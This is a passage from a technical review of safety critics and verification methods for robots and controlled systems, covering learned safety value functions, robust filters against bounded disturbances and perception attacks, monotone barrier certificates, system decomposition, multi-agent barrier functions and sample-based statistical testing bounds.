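Jang and colleagues illustrate this on a small map of square cells. In each cell, the controller picks one direction. The machine moves that way with probability 0.6, moves to each of the other neighbouring cells with probability 0.1, and stays put with probability 0.1. Entering a grey cell or leaving the map counts as failure. The survival curves from three starting cells begin differently but eventually fall at the same rate. The values of φ run from 0.286 to 1, so in the long run the machine is a little over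 a quarter as likely to survive from the worst starting cell as from the best.

A network ψ(s, a) rates actions and is trained on recorded transitions, together with an estimate of ρ. One part of the loss enforces the eigenvalue equation, and another keeps the highest value of ψ at 1, which rules out the solution that is zero everywhere. There is no discount factor and no contraction. Like the binary equation, this one has other solutions, but *EigenSafe* (2025), the preprint with the proofs, shows that every other real solution is negative somewhere, so a penalty on negative values steers training away from them.

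That proof requires the safe states to form a closed, bounded set and the noise to spread the next state smoothly. The machine must also be able to reach any part of the safe set from any other part before failing. Jang and colleagues argue that these conditions are mild because joints have limits and noise keeps real machines from getting locked into a cycle. The last condition is doubtful for tasks that cannot be undone. In their own test, for example, a robot arm pours almonds from a bowl into a pan, and noise will not return them to the bowl.

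Jang and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, on a lunar lander (8 state variables), a one-legged hopper (11), a running half-cheetah (17) and a four-legged robot balancing a ball on a plate (30). Training pushed ρ towards a target of 1, and the estimates rose towards it in all four tasks. They compared the reward and the time to the first failure with those of three other methods, over 60 episodes per task. They report a better balance between the two, although their introduction calls the results only "comparable" to modern baselines. These tasks have many more dimensions than the pendulum, but the evidence is empirical. The theory requires the eigenvalue equation to hold at every state, but training checks it only on samples.

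For the almond task, the network received 776 numbers at each step: 384 from each of two camera images and eight from the arm. The training data contained 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failures, with at least 50 examples of each of four kinds of failure. At each step, a controller trained on the demonstrations proposed 50 actions, and the filter ranked them by ψ and chose the tenth best. Choosing the best worked less well, probably because the top-ranked actions tended to be unlike those in the data. In 20 trials per setting, the controller with the tenth-best rule was safer and more successful than the same controller without the filter, and it also did better than one trained only on the successful demonstrations. In one unfiltered run, ψ dropped sharply when the gripper gripped the bowl poorly, well before the almonds spilled.

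The ranking is relative, so the filter picks one of the 50 actions even if all of them are dangerous. Jang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends on recorded failures and may confuse safe regions with regions where it has little data. While the controller is still learning, it can overestimate safety.

### Disturbances with known limits

The yes-or-no question makes sense again if disturbances cannot exceed a known size. Castellano and colleagues treat only deterministic systems, but their equation extends naturally to a disturbance d that takes its worst allowed value:

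$$b(s,a) = i(s) + (1-i(s))\,\max_d \min_{a'} b(f(s,a,d),a')$$

If an action has value 0, every allowed disturbance leads to a state that also has an action with value 0. The accepted states therefore still form a control-invariant safe set, and this argument does not depend on the dimension either. On the pendulum, the system could never enter the accepted set from outside, but now a favorable disturbance may carry it in.

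Training gets harder because each recorded transition contains only one disturbance, while the label requires the worst one. Rao and colleagues train a second network, the adversary, to find it. In their equation, the adversary's choice of disturbance can depend on the controller's action. Their safety proof for finite tables covers every sequence of disturbances, but a learned adversary can miss the worst case, and the critic then rates a dangerous action too highly. The search for disturbances therefore has to be reliable, whereas failing to find a safe action only makes the critic more cautious.

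Accounting for the worst-case disturbance shrinks the safe set. In the one-variable example of Li, Lee and colleagues, the state follows x′ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), with a control u between −1 and 1 and a disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5. The state must get below −1 without falling to −2. Without control or disturbance, it drifts away from zero, so the control must overcome both the drift and the disturbance. It can do this from any state between −2 and 0.5. Without the disturbance, the upper limit would be 1.

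Model errors can go into the same term. The car from the first section, which needs about 125 metres to stop from 100 miles per hour, needs about 139 if its brakes are 10% weaker than the model assumes. A critic that is exact for the model would label gaps between those two distances safe, but the real car would crash. A critic that allows for any braking strength within 10% of the modelled value would label those gaps unsafe.

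Li, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating such limits from earlier data or a physical model. For the drone race, they allowed for an error of up to 0.1 metres per second squared in the rival's acceleration, a tenth of the maximum each drone could command along any axis. The proof does not cover larger errors.

The worst case becomes less typical as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose that several independent errors, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, add up in their effect on the robot. With two errors, the worst total is about 2.4 standard deviations from the average. With forty, it is about 11, which in practice never happens. A critic that guards against this total may forbid much of what a humanoid could safely do. Assuming tighter limits on the errors would let the robot do more but leave some combinations of errors uncovered.

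### Imperfect measurements and GUARDIAN

All of this assumes that the critic receives the true state, an assumption that Rao and colleagues list among the limitations of their method. The theorem fails without it. The toy car has to brake at once when it is six cells from the wall at speed 3. But if its sensor reads seven cells, even an exact critic lets it keep its speed, because a car seven cells away would move to four cells away, where it could still stop from speed 3.

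GUARDIAN, which Rober and colleagues published in February 2026, guards against this by checking every state that the machine could be in. It is designed for machines in which a neural network estimates the state from camera images or other measurements, which an attacker may have altered by up to a known amount ε. The safety value V, computed on a grid in advance, allows for bounded disturbances. At each step, the filter works as follows:

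1. A network verifier computes the range of estimates that any measurement within ε of the received one could produce.
2. The filter widens this range by the estimator's largest error on unaltered measurements. The result is a box that must contain the true state.
3. For the proposed action, it finds the lowest V that could follow from any state in the box and any allowed disturbance.
4. If that number is zero or more, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter chooses the action for which the number is highest.

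Rober and colleagues prove that a machine that starts in the largest safe set never leaves it if two conditions hold. First, V is smooth near the edge of the set, and neighbouring states there share a safe direction of control, such as steering right when an aircraft is near the left edge of a runway. Second, whenever the filter intervenes, the box is small enough that all the doubtful states in it share one such direction.

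Under these conditions, the filter does not need to know the aircraft's exact state. Some rudder angle is safe for the true state, and full right rudder is at least as good as that angle for every doubtful state in the box. The proof covers a single control input, for which the safe direction can only be "more", "less" or "either". Rober and colleagues say the method may work in practice with several inputs.

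Engineers can check the first condition in advance, but the second has to be checked while the machine is running. In a one-variable test with a safe range from −1 to 1, the guarantee holds unless the box extends both below −0.9899 and above 0.9899. In that case, the filter cannot determine which edge of the safe range is closer, and the theorem does not include a fallback.

The main test used the simulated aircraft that taxis by camera, which has three state variables and a runway 20 metres wide. With the filter, an attack on the images no longer steered the aircraft off the runway. For a few metres, the box of possible states extended past the runway's edge, but the filter applied a full right turn, and all 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the images stayed on the runway. Each decision took about 0.03 seconds, within the 0.1-second control step.

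A second test used a vehicle that had four state variables and measured its distance to four landmarks. The vehicle had two control inputs, but Rober and colleagues could split it into two systems with one input each. GUARDIAN kept all sample paths safe for both landmark layouts, whereas an ordinary reachability filter did not. GUARDIAN also became more cautious where the measurements were easier to corrupt.

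The main obstacle to larger machines is the number of state variables, not the number of pixels. The grid for V grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which Rober and colleagues name as the bottleneck, while the verifier's work grows only polynomially with the number of layers and of neurons per layer. Another difficulty is the bound on the estimator's largest error. They assume that engineers can determine and verify it after training, but it has to hold for every state the machine may meet, which is the coverage problem again. They plan to replace the grid with learned or latent critics. Their theorem relies on the exact V, so it would not apply to a learned critic until someone had bounded that critic's errors.

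## Whether dimension or missing structure is the obstacle

The coverage calculation, in which ten variables already required ten billion samples, treats the machine as a black box, so each sample covers only its close neighbours. The growth in samples could mean that guarantees weaken as the number of state variables rises, or that this happens only when how the variables affect one another is unknown.

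The slowest benchmark for set-based training had only two variables, which counts against dimension as the obstacle. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) makes the strongest case that the obstacle is missing structure. It reports a safety proof for a simulated network with 13,659 state variables, which a laptop found in 13 minutes.

### Order in place of samples

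A system is *monotone* if raising a state variable or an input never lowers any variable at the next step:

$$x \le y \ \text{ and } \ u \le v \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x,u) \le f(y,v)$$

Here x ≤ y means that no entry of x exceeds the matching entry of y. Motorway traffic can preserve this order, because extra cars on one segment now never lead to fewer cars on any segment later. A failure set is *upper-closed* if every state larger than a failed state has also failed. An example is the set of states in which at least one segment has a density above 40.

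These two properties make a safety problem much easier. The worst disturbance is always the highest one. If every input has a lowest setting, that setting is always the safest action, so a controller that always uses it is safe whenever some controller is.

Alavi and colleagues proved that a system of this kind is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate. With positive values meaning safe, this is a function B that never rises when the state does. To check one, they divide the state space into boxes. Each box has a bottom corner, where every variable is at its lowest, and a top corner, where every variable is at its highest. There are three conditions:

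1. B is at least zero at the top corner of every box that covers starting states.
2. B is negative at the bottom corner of every box that covers failure states.
3. If B is at least zero at the bottom corner of a box, it is also at least zero at the state that follows the top corner.

If a state x in a box has B(x) at least zero, then B is also at least zero at the bottom corner, which is no larger than x, so the third condition applies. The state after x is no larger than the state after the top corner, so B is at least zero at the state after x as well. One simulated step therefore covers every state in the box, however many variables there are, without a Lipschitz constant.

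The boxes can still be too coarse. In a two-segment traffic example, densities run from 0 to 50, traffic starts with both below 10, and failure means a density above 40. Four boxes cover every state, and the largest runs from (0, 0) to (40, 40). Its bottom corner, an empty road, is a starting state, but one step after its top corner the first segment reaches a density of 41.7, so the third condition fails. Splitting the boxes until every check passed produced 103,000 of them, even though the system is monotone and has only two variables.

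Checking states further ahead avoids this. In a *K-step certificate*, the third condition covers the first K states from the bottom corner and then the state K steps after the top corner. With K = 100, the jam at (40, 40) has time to drain, and the original four boxes are enough. Training took 0.05 seconds.

However, a K-step certificate does not give a control-invariant safe set. The four-box certificate can accept a state in which both densities are 39.9, even though the first segment's density exceeds 40 one step later. The proof covers only trajectories that start in the initial set, so a safety filter could not use the sign of B to determine whether other states are safe.

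### Thousands of variables

Alavi and colleagues proved that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with the number of variables n, if the number of boxes does not depend on n. When a proof fails, their algorithm shrinks each box along one axis at a time. This takes n short searches per box, whereas halving every axis would produce 2ⁿ smaller boxes.

The sample count in all the benchmarks equals n + 3K + 1. The n probably comes from the failure set, since describing "at least one variable is too high" takes one box per variable. The remaining 3K + 1 is consistent with simulated runs of K steps from a few corners, and the number of corners does not depend on n.

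| System | State variables | K | Samples | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators wired like a power-grid test case | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 |
| Oscillators, all connected to each other | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 396 |
| Interacting populations (Lotka–Volterra) | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 |
| Ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 14,113 |

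On every system in the table, FOSSIL found no certificate within 12 hours and a method based on Lipschitz bounds ran out of memory. On the much smaller population model with two variables, FOSSIL took 47.5 seconds and the Lipschitz method took 85.9 seconds with a million samples, while the monotone method took 5.2 seconds with nine samples. With three variables, neither FOSSIL nor the Lipschitz method finished within 12 hours. Neither exploits monotonicity, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of assuming it.

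The network's architecture also mattered. Two older kinds of monotone network produced no certificate within 12 hours for either the traffic example or the 2,000-population example. The successful design includes the largest state variable as a built-in feature, which is already close to the required certificate when failure means that any one variable is too high.

These problems are also easier than their size suggests. Suppose all 1,000 traffic segments have a density of 10 and cars enter at the highest permitted rate of 7.5. About 7.55 then leave each segment, so the first segment empties slightly and the others stay at 10. Because the system is monotone, traffic that starts below 10 everywhere stays below 10. The benchmark starts below 5 and fails above 40, so this calculation proves that the benchmark is safe for any number of segments.

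The oscillators have an even shorter safety proof. The coupling only pulls their phases together, so with all controls switched off the highest phase never rises. It starts at no more than 11.25 degrees and therefore stays below the 22.5-degree limit. The algorithm found its certificates without access to the equations, which is an achievement, but its success here is weak evidence that it would work on large systems without such a simple proof.

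### Checking the pendulum

The inverted pendulum passes the first half of the test. With the masses and lengths in *Rational Neural Network Controllers* (2023), one short time step h gives roughly

$$\theta' = \theta + h\,\omega, \qquad \omega' = \omega + h\,(19.6\sin\theta - 13.3\,\omega + 26.7\,u)$$

where u is the torque. Raising ω or u never lowers either variable, as long as h is below 0.075 seconds. Raising θ increases the pull of gravity in the direction of the lean as long as the rod is within 90 degrees of upright. The dynamics are therefore monotone in every state that has not failed.

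The failure set is the problem, because the rod can fall either way. A rod at −90 degrees has failed but a rod at 0, which is a larger state, has not, so the set is not upper-closed. Preventing falls to one side alone would be easy, because the motor could push as hard as possible towards the other. Separate certificates for the two sides would therefore rely on opposite actions, and in general, having both certificates does not guarantee that the system can avoid both failures. For example, a machine that must jump three metres left or right at every step can avoid either wall of a two-metre corridor, but not both.

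Fixing the controller first does not help either. The corner checks work only if the controller's torque never falls as the state rises, but balancing the rod means pushing left when it leans right. Suppose the motor applies a restoring torque of k newton-metres per radian of lean. The rod stays up only if k is more than 0.736, and the combined system is then no longer monotone near upright. Reversing the sign of one variable does not solve this, because it reverses both the effect of velocity on angle and the effect of angle on velocity.

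The monotone theory handles a system with 13,659 variables but not the pendulum, which has two. This counts against the view that dimension is the main obstacle, but it also limits how useful the monotone results are for safety critics, because the pendulum is their standard test case.

### Embedding any system in a monotone one

Alavi and colleagues reply that the assumption loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the construction, which replaces each of the n variables with a lower and an upper bound, giving 2n variables. The upper bound on a variable changes according to the least favourable values within the bounds, high for variables that push it up and low for those that push it down. Simulating the bounds once then gives a box containing every state the original system could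 reach.

The larger system is monotone in what *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (2020) calls the southeast order, which ranks boxes by containment. If one box contains another now, it will still contain it later. This also handles the two-sided failure set, because when a box touches either end, it and every box containing it have failed.

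The price is precision, since a box cannot record that two variables move together. Take a machine whose position x₁ changes at the rate x₂ and whose controller applies the force −2x₁ − 3x₂. Every path returns to rest at zero. Now let a and b be half the width of the box in position and velocity. The bounds follow

$$\dot a = b, \qquad \dot b = 2a - 3b$$

and the solution grows like e^{0.56t}. If a and b both start at 1, the box is about 300 times as wide in position after ten seconds, while the real machine has stopped. The embedding would report a possible failure for a machine that never comes near one. *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020) notes that every system has a unique best embedding of this kind, with tighter boxes than any other, but the best boxes are still boxes.

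Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, show that no controller can keep this machine's state inside a box around the rest position. In the corner where position and velocity are both at their upper limits, the machine is still moving outwards, and a force acts directly only on its velocity, so it cannot stop the position from passing its limit. They regard this as inherent to many mechanical systems driven by forces.

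Their remedy is to change the shape of the set. In skewed coordinates that mix position and velocity, the same controller makes each coordinate shrink independently, so a box in those coordinates works, and it is a slanted parallelogram in the original ones. They can also add faces, for instance by limiting the sum of position and velocity as well as each separately. The skewed box requires a model and a controller that brings the machine to rest without oscillating.

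Harapanahalli and Coogan trained neural controllers together with such sets. For a Segway with three state variables and 2% uncertainty in every parameter, their method took 150 seconds, compared with 2,758 seconds for a method that samples the boundary of the safe set. But the set it certified had only about 1% of the volume (0.00152 against 0.158). They also tested lines of 4 to 28 vehicles, each with a position and a velocity, so the number of state variables rose from 8 to 56. Training time rose from 7 seconds to 1,040, roughly as the 2.6th power of the number of variables, which is far from exponential. These vehicles are driven by forces, as robots are.

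Alavi and colleagues did not test an embedding because all their benchmarks are already monotone. An embedding would also weaken their method's main advantage, that it needs only a simulator, because the bounds have to come from equations or at least from knowing which variables increase or decrease which others. Even the basic assumption of monotonicity must come from prior knowledge, since a finite number of queries can disprove it but never confirm it.

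### Splitting a system into parts

Another kind of structure is independence between parts. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition*, a 2016 paper, splits a system into *self-contained subsystems*, each of which evolves independently of any variable outside it. Subsystems can share variables. For example, a car's sideways and forward positions both depend on its heading, but neither position affects the other, so an engineer can analyse each position together with the heading. The paper solved a six-dimensional quadrotor problem that standard methods could not handle.

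*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) splits a ten-dimensional quadcopter model into two subsystems with four variables each and one with two. With 100 grid points per axis, this reduces the number of points from 10^20 to about 200 million, which fit in 0.8 gigabytes. The result is exact only if the subsystems are fully separate or self-contained.

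Other systems need approximations. Bansal and colleagues describe one that treats the variables linking two parts as disturbances. This is safe if the disturbance covers every value those variables can take, but it guards against combinations that may never occur. *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition* (2019) uses chains of overlapping parts and overestimates the set of dangerous states. For a five-variable car, the suggested splits reduce the computation from k⁵ to k⁴ or k³, where k is the number of grid points per axis. These reductions let grid methods handle a few more dimensions, which is enough for a drone but not for a humanoid.

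In September 2026, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, who also developed the monotone certificates, combined monotonicity with splitting the system into parts. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* requires each part to be monotone, but not the whole system. Each part gets its own certificate, with an allowance for the influence of its neighbours. If a matrix inequality based on the connections between the parts holds, these allowances can never add up to a loss of safety, and the sum of the small certificates is a certificate for the whole system.

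They also proved that any system can be split this way if the direction in which each variable pushes each other variable never changes. Their largest test was a loop of 50 genes in which the last suppresses the first. It took 15 minutes and 3,100 samples, compared with 0.4 minutes and 310 samples for five genes.

The failure set in that test fills only about one part in 10^35 of the state space, because all 50 concentrations must exceed 0.8 at the same moment. The first gene alone is enough to show that the system never reaches this set. Its concentration starts at 0.2 or below and can never rise above 0.2, because it decays at a rate of ten times its own level while production never exceeds 1. The method requires failure sets of this form, in which every part has to be in its own unsafe range at once, whereas a robot usually fails when any one part does.

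### One barrier function for many agents

A swarm of drones has thousands of state variables, but most pairs of drones are too far apart to affect each other. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024), from Chuchu Fan's group at MIT, uses this to share one barrier function among all the drones. Each drone applies the function to itself and to whatever its sensors detect nearby. The function is a graph neural network, so it accepts any number of neighbours. The paper proves that one such function, if valid, certifies a swarm of any size.

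The proof assumes that all agents follow the same dynamics, though Zhang and colleagues say the approach can extend to mixed teams. It also assumes that each agent can sense far enough ahead to still have a safe action when it first detects an obstacle. A drone that sees five metres ahead but needs six to stop would violate this assumption.

Training used 8 agents and testing more than 1,000. If each drone has twelve state variables, 1,024 drones have 12,288, about as many as the largest oscillator network. The theorem applies only if the barrier function is valid, which would rule out all collisions, but training produces only what Zhang and colleagues call a candidate. In complex environments with nonlinear dynamics, the success rate was over 55%, up from less than 10% for their earlier version. In crowded two-dimensional courses, it was over 95%.

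*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method from the group that learns the barrier function and the controller together, without needing a model of the dynamics. It was as safe as the most cautious baselines in three simulators, and the evidence for it is also empirical.

*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) adds the missing check. It limits each agent to a fixed number of neighbours and runs a neural-network verifier on the agent's barrier function, with an allowance for model error. The rate of change of each agent's safety value must be at least a weighted sum of its own value and its neighbours' values, and the neighbours' weights cannot be negative. If an agent's value reaches zero while its neighbours are safe, that sum is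 zero or more, so the value cannot drop below zero. This is again an ordering condition, applied to the safety values instead of the states.

The verifier then has to cover only each agent's neighbourhood rather than the whole fleet. If an agent has four variables and three neighbours, the verifier handles 16 inputs, whether there are ten agents or a thousand. Zhou and colleagues can also reuse a certificate from a small system in a larger one built from the same local patterns. Sixteen inputs is still well above the six state variables of the largest critic that Yang and colleagues verified, so the neighbourhoods have to stay small or simple.

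### What robots have

Mathematically, the obstacle seems to be missing structure rather than dimension, since a proof can cover thousands of variables when the right structure is present. But engineers most want learned critics for legged robots, manipulation and camera-based control, which mostly lack the structures these proofs use.

A legged robot has the pendulum's problem at many joints. Its motors apply torques, so a box in joint angles and velocities has the difficulty that Harapanahalli and Coogan describe. Any joint that holds its position against a push needs a restoring force, which breaks monotonicity in those variables. Contact with the floor also breaks it, because the floor pushes back harder the further a foot presses into it. Splitting the robot into subsystems is difficult too, since swinging one leg moves the trunk and therefore every other joint. Yang and colleagues verified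 a critic for a robot dog by leaving the legs out of the model, which assumes that another controller handles them.

A robot arm may come closer if it moves slowly and has high gear ratios, because each joint then behaves almost independently and an engineer could treat the remaining coupling as a disturbance. Seven joints would become seven problems with two variables each. Solving them might prove that every joint stays within its limits, but not that the arm avoids a table, because the position of the hand depends on all the joints at once. Once the arm touches something soft or loose, such as the bag of sweets, there is no agreed list of variables to order or split. Groups of similar warehouse robots do have the structure that shared barrier functions need, but it helps only with avoiding obstacles and each other, not with what each robot does with its hands.

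Camera data lacks even this order, because a brighter pixel or a higher latent value is not a larger state in any useful sense. *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* (2026) lists perception systems among the components that nobody can describe from first principles, and gives this as a reason to work from data. However, data alone cannot establish that a system is monotone. An engineer could build a world model from monotone networks so that its predictions preserve an order by design, but would still have to show that the real scene preserves the same order.

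## What tests can establish where proof is out of reach

When a robot lacks the structure a proof needs, engineers can still run it from many random starting states and count the failures. They can use the count to make a precise statement about the failure rate, and they need no more runs for a humanoid with 86 state variables than for a pendulum with two.

Let p be the probability that a run from a random start ends in failure. If the runs are independent, all N of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. For a robot with a failure rate of ε or more, that probability is at most (1 − ε)^N, which is no larger than β if

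$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln(1/(1-\varepsilon))}$$

An engineer who sees N runs without a failure can therefore say, with confidence 1 − β, that the failure rate is below ε. Here, confidence 1 − β means that a robot with a failure rate of ε or more would pass the test with probability at most β.

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. Cutting β, which is one minus the confidence level, from 5% to 10^-16 multiplies the number of runs by only 12, whereas dividing ε, the failure rate to be ruled out, by ten multiplies it by ten. A simulator can supply millions of runs, but a real robot that needs three minutes per run would take 15 hours for 299 runs and 17 years for 3 million.

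A few failures do not spoil the method. With k failures in N runs, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

which is the zero-failure bound when k is 0. For 1% at 95% confidence, one failure raises the number of runs from 299 to 473. The engineer has to choose N before testing, because someone who keeps adding runs until the record looks good will too often get a good record by luck.

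### What a low failure rate leaves open

The bound holds for starting states drawn from the same distribution as those tested, for runs of the same length, and for the simulator or machine used in the tests. A run that stops just before a fall counts as a success, as it does in the labels for the humanoid critics.

The number of runs needed does not depend on dimension because the bound concerns only probability, not distance. Suppose the starts are spread evenly over a cube and one in a million fails. The failing starts could form a smaller cube, whose side would span 0.1% of each variable's range in two dimensions, 25% in ten and 71% in forty. So 3 million clean runs in forty dimensions cannot rule out a dangerous region that spans most of the range of every variable. A robot whose task takes it into that region will fail far more often than the tests suggest. Marzari and colleagues point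 out that a learned controller affects which states it encounters, so random starts may differ greatly from the states it meets in use.

Covering the whole space brings the dimension back. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, asked how many random runs it takes to map all the states a system can be in at a given time, with an error of at most r. (One of them is Mallada, who also worked on the binary critic.) Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the answer grows as

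$$\left(\frac{e^{LT} R}{r}\right)^{n}$$

where n is the state dimension, R the size of the starting set, T the time and L a limit on how fast nearby paths separate. Halving r multiplies the number of runs by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. If nearby paths can double their distance every second, each extra second has the same effect. Liu and colleagues proved that no way of turning independent random runs into a map avoids this growth on every system.

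Tests that cover the right states can still miss failures that develop over time. Marzari and colleagues warn that a controller that is robust at every step can still fail because small errors add up. If each step fails with probability 1 in 10,000, independently of the others, a run of 10,000 steps fails with probability 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. At 50 steps a second, that run lasts 200 seconds. To get the failure rate per run below 1%, the rate per step has to be about one in a million. Showing that takes about 3 million failure-free steps, or about as many as in 299 whole runs. Testing whole runs is better because it doesn't require the steps to be independent.

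### DeepReach and the correction step

Researchers have applied these bounds most thoroughly to DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020), which trains a network to give the safety value V for each state and time, up to a fixed horizon. Training samples states and times at random instead of filling a grid, and penalises the network where its output doesn't satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The network also supplies a controller, which always chooses the action that raises V fastest. Since the network can be wrong, the states it gives a positive value are only a candidate safe set.

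Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, corrected the candidate by moving the cut-off away from zero:

1. Draw N random states whose learned value is above the current cut-off. (The first batch has no cut-off.)
2. Simulate the learned controller from each of them.
3. If any run fails, raise the cut-off to the highest learned value among the failed starts and return to step 1.
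4. If no run fails, accept all the states above the cut-off.

If three runs fail, from starts with learned values of −0.2, 0.05 and 0.12, the new cut-off is 0.12.

This is a form of *scenario optimisation*, which seeks the best value of some quantity, here the lowest cut-off, under a condition that should hold for every state. The method imposes the condition only on N random states and bounds the probability that a new state breaks it. Lin and Bansal used the requirement N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), which gives 75,683 runs per batch for ε = 0.001 and β = 10^-16. The last batch is also an ordinary zero-failure test on fresh states, which would need only about 36,800 runs.

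The procedure can pass on any batch, so the chance of accepting a bad set can rise from β to at most β times the number of batches. This hardly matters when β is 10^-16, but when β is 5%, four batches could raise the chance to 19%.

| Problem | State variables | Safe set lost | Failures in a million fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car avoiding a circle | 3 | 0% | 32 |
| One car reaching a circle | 3 | 10% | – |
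| Rocket landing | 6 | – | 5 |
| Three cars avoiding each other | 9 | 26% | 5 |

The failure rates are far below the permitted 1,000 per million. Lin and Bansal take the larger loss in the nine-variable problem as a sign that the network is less accurate in higher dimensions, but three figures are weak evidence of a trend.

A single cut-off shrinks the safe set more than necessary when the errors are concentrated in one region. Lin and Bansal deliberately stopped training a network early, and most of the resulting errors occurred near one heading of the car, but the correction shrank the safe set at every heading. They then trained another network to predict where runs would fail, sorted the states into ten groups by that prediction, and corrected each group separately, which enlarged the safe set by 35%.

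### Allowing some failures

A single failure with a high learned value can also raise the cut-off considerably. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) therefore uses the version of the bound that allows k failures. In the three-car problem, lowering the guaranteed safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the accepted share of the state space from 56% to 81%. The lower level permits about 26 times as many failures, so whether the trade is a good one depends on the use.

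*Conformal prediction*, the ranking method behind the calibrated latent filters, gives the same bound. Here it ranks N simulated runs by their lowest safety margins, and a new run from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. If k of the N runs failed, N − k of those places are above the worst successful run, so the new run is safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1).

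That probability is an average over all the test sets the engineer might have drawn. For one particular test set, the share of safe starts follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1, and its tail is exactly the binomial sum above. For example, 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs give 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region is safe. Lin and Bansal proved that *split conformal prediction*, the usual form of conformal prediction, is in general a case of scenario optimisation.

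Neither method can make up for a poor network. When the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones, Lin and Bansal recovered no safe set at a permitted failure rate of 1 in 10,000. They retrained the network on simulated outcomes, giving more weight to errors that overestimated safety, and then recovered a safe set covering 19% of the state space.

Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, improved the training itself. They simulated many random control sequences from selected states, kept the best, and used the results as approximate labels alongside the equation. With ε = 0.001, the verified share of the state space rose from 71% to 94% for a quadrotor with 13 variables, and from 0% to 76% for a model race car with seven. The race car took longer to train than the quadrotor or a 40-variable system, and the researchers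 conclude that the effort depends mainly on the complexity of the problem.

### Tests under changed conditions

All these guarantees require new runs to come from the same distribution as the tests. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) meets this condition by scoring whole trajectories from independent starting states. The successive states of a single trajectory would not qualify, because each depends on the one before. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) mentions a weighted form of conformal prediction that corrects for a changed distribution, but the engineer must know how much more or less likely each case has become, which nobody knows for a robot in a new building.

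Other extensions deal with an uncertain model or an uncertain state. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) puts conformal error bars around a learned model's predictions and checks whether the system is likely to stay safe for a fixed number of steps. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) verifies fixed controllers that observe the state only through imperfect perception, and leaves the design of an optimal controller under such uncertainty to future work.

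Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, run tests during operation, in a simulated race between two drones with 12 state variables. The drone follows its learned controller inside a region that the researchers tested beforehand, or inside a ball of states that it tests on the spot with 158 simulated runs. If a run fails, the ball shrinks and the drone tests again. A planner with no guarantee takes over outside both regions, which happened at 38% of control steps.

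To keep the number of runs that low, Smith and colleagues had to allow a failure rate of 10%. Even so, a decision took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100-millisecond control step. They state that their bounds apply to the distributions they sampled, not to the states the drone meets in flight. They also leave a guarantee for the whole shrinking procedure to future work.

The proof for the region tested beforehand has another gap. It bounds how far nearby paths drift apart at each of 30 time steps separately, each with 90% probability, but then assumes that all 30 bounds hold at once. By the formula that Smith and colleagues use, a joint bound would take about 740 samples instead of 158.

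### Generating scenarios from the doubtful region

Test results can also show where a controller needs more training. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) proposes a method that starts from a trained controller. "Probably approximately safe" means that, with high confidence, the failure rate stays below a stated limit.

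A neural network compresses the states the controller has met into short latent vectors. The method then fits two linear barrier functions to these vectors, using 1,000 sampled runs. One encloses a strict region with a low permitted failure rate, and the other encloses a larger region with a higher permitted rate. States between the two boundaries are doubtful, so the method generates new ones there and resumes training from them, or from starting states that tend to lead to them.

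Prashant and Easwaran tested this on a four-legged simulated walker called Ant and on the cart and pole, with the controller working from images. The two limits on the failure rate came closer together:

| Task | Before extra training | After extra training | After the same amount of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11% and 41% | 9% and 18% | 20% and 45% |
| Cart and pole | 21% and 48% | 10% and 15% | 21% and 43% |

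The extra training helped, but a failure-rate limit of 15% or 18% is much too high for a dangerous machine. The sample size does not explain the high limit, because 1,000 runs without a failure would have shown a failure rate below 0.7% at the 99.9% confidence Prashant and Easwaran chose.

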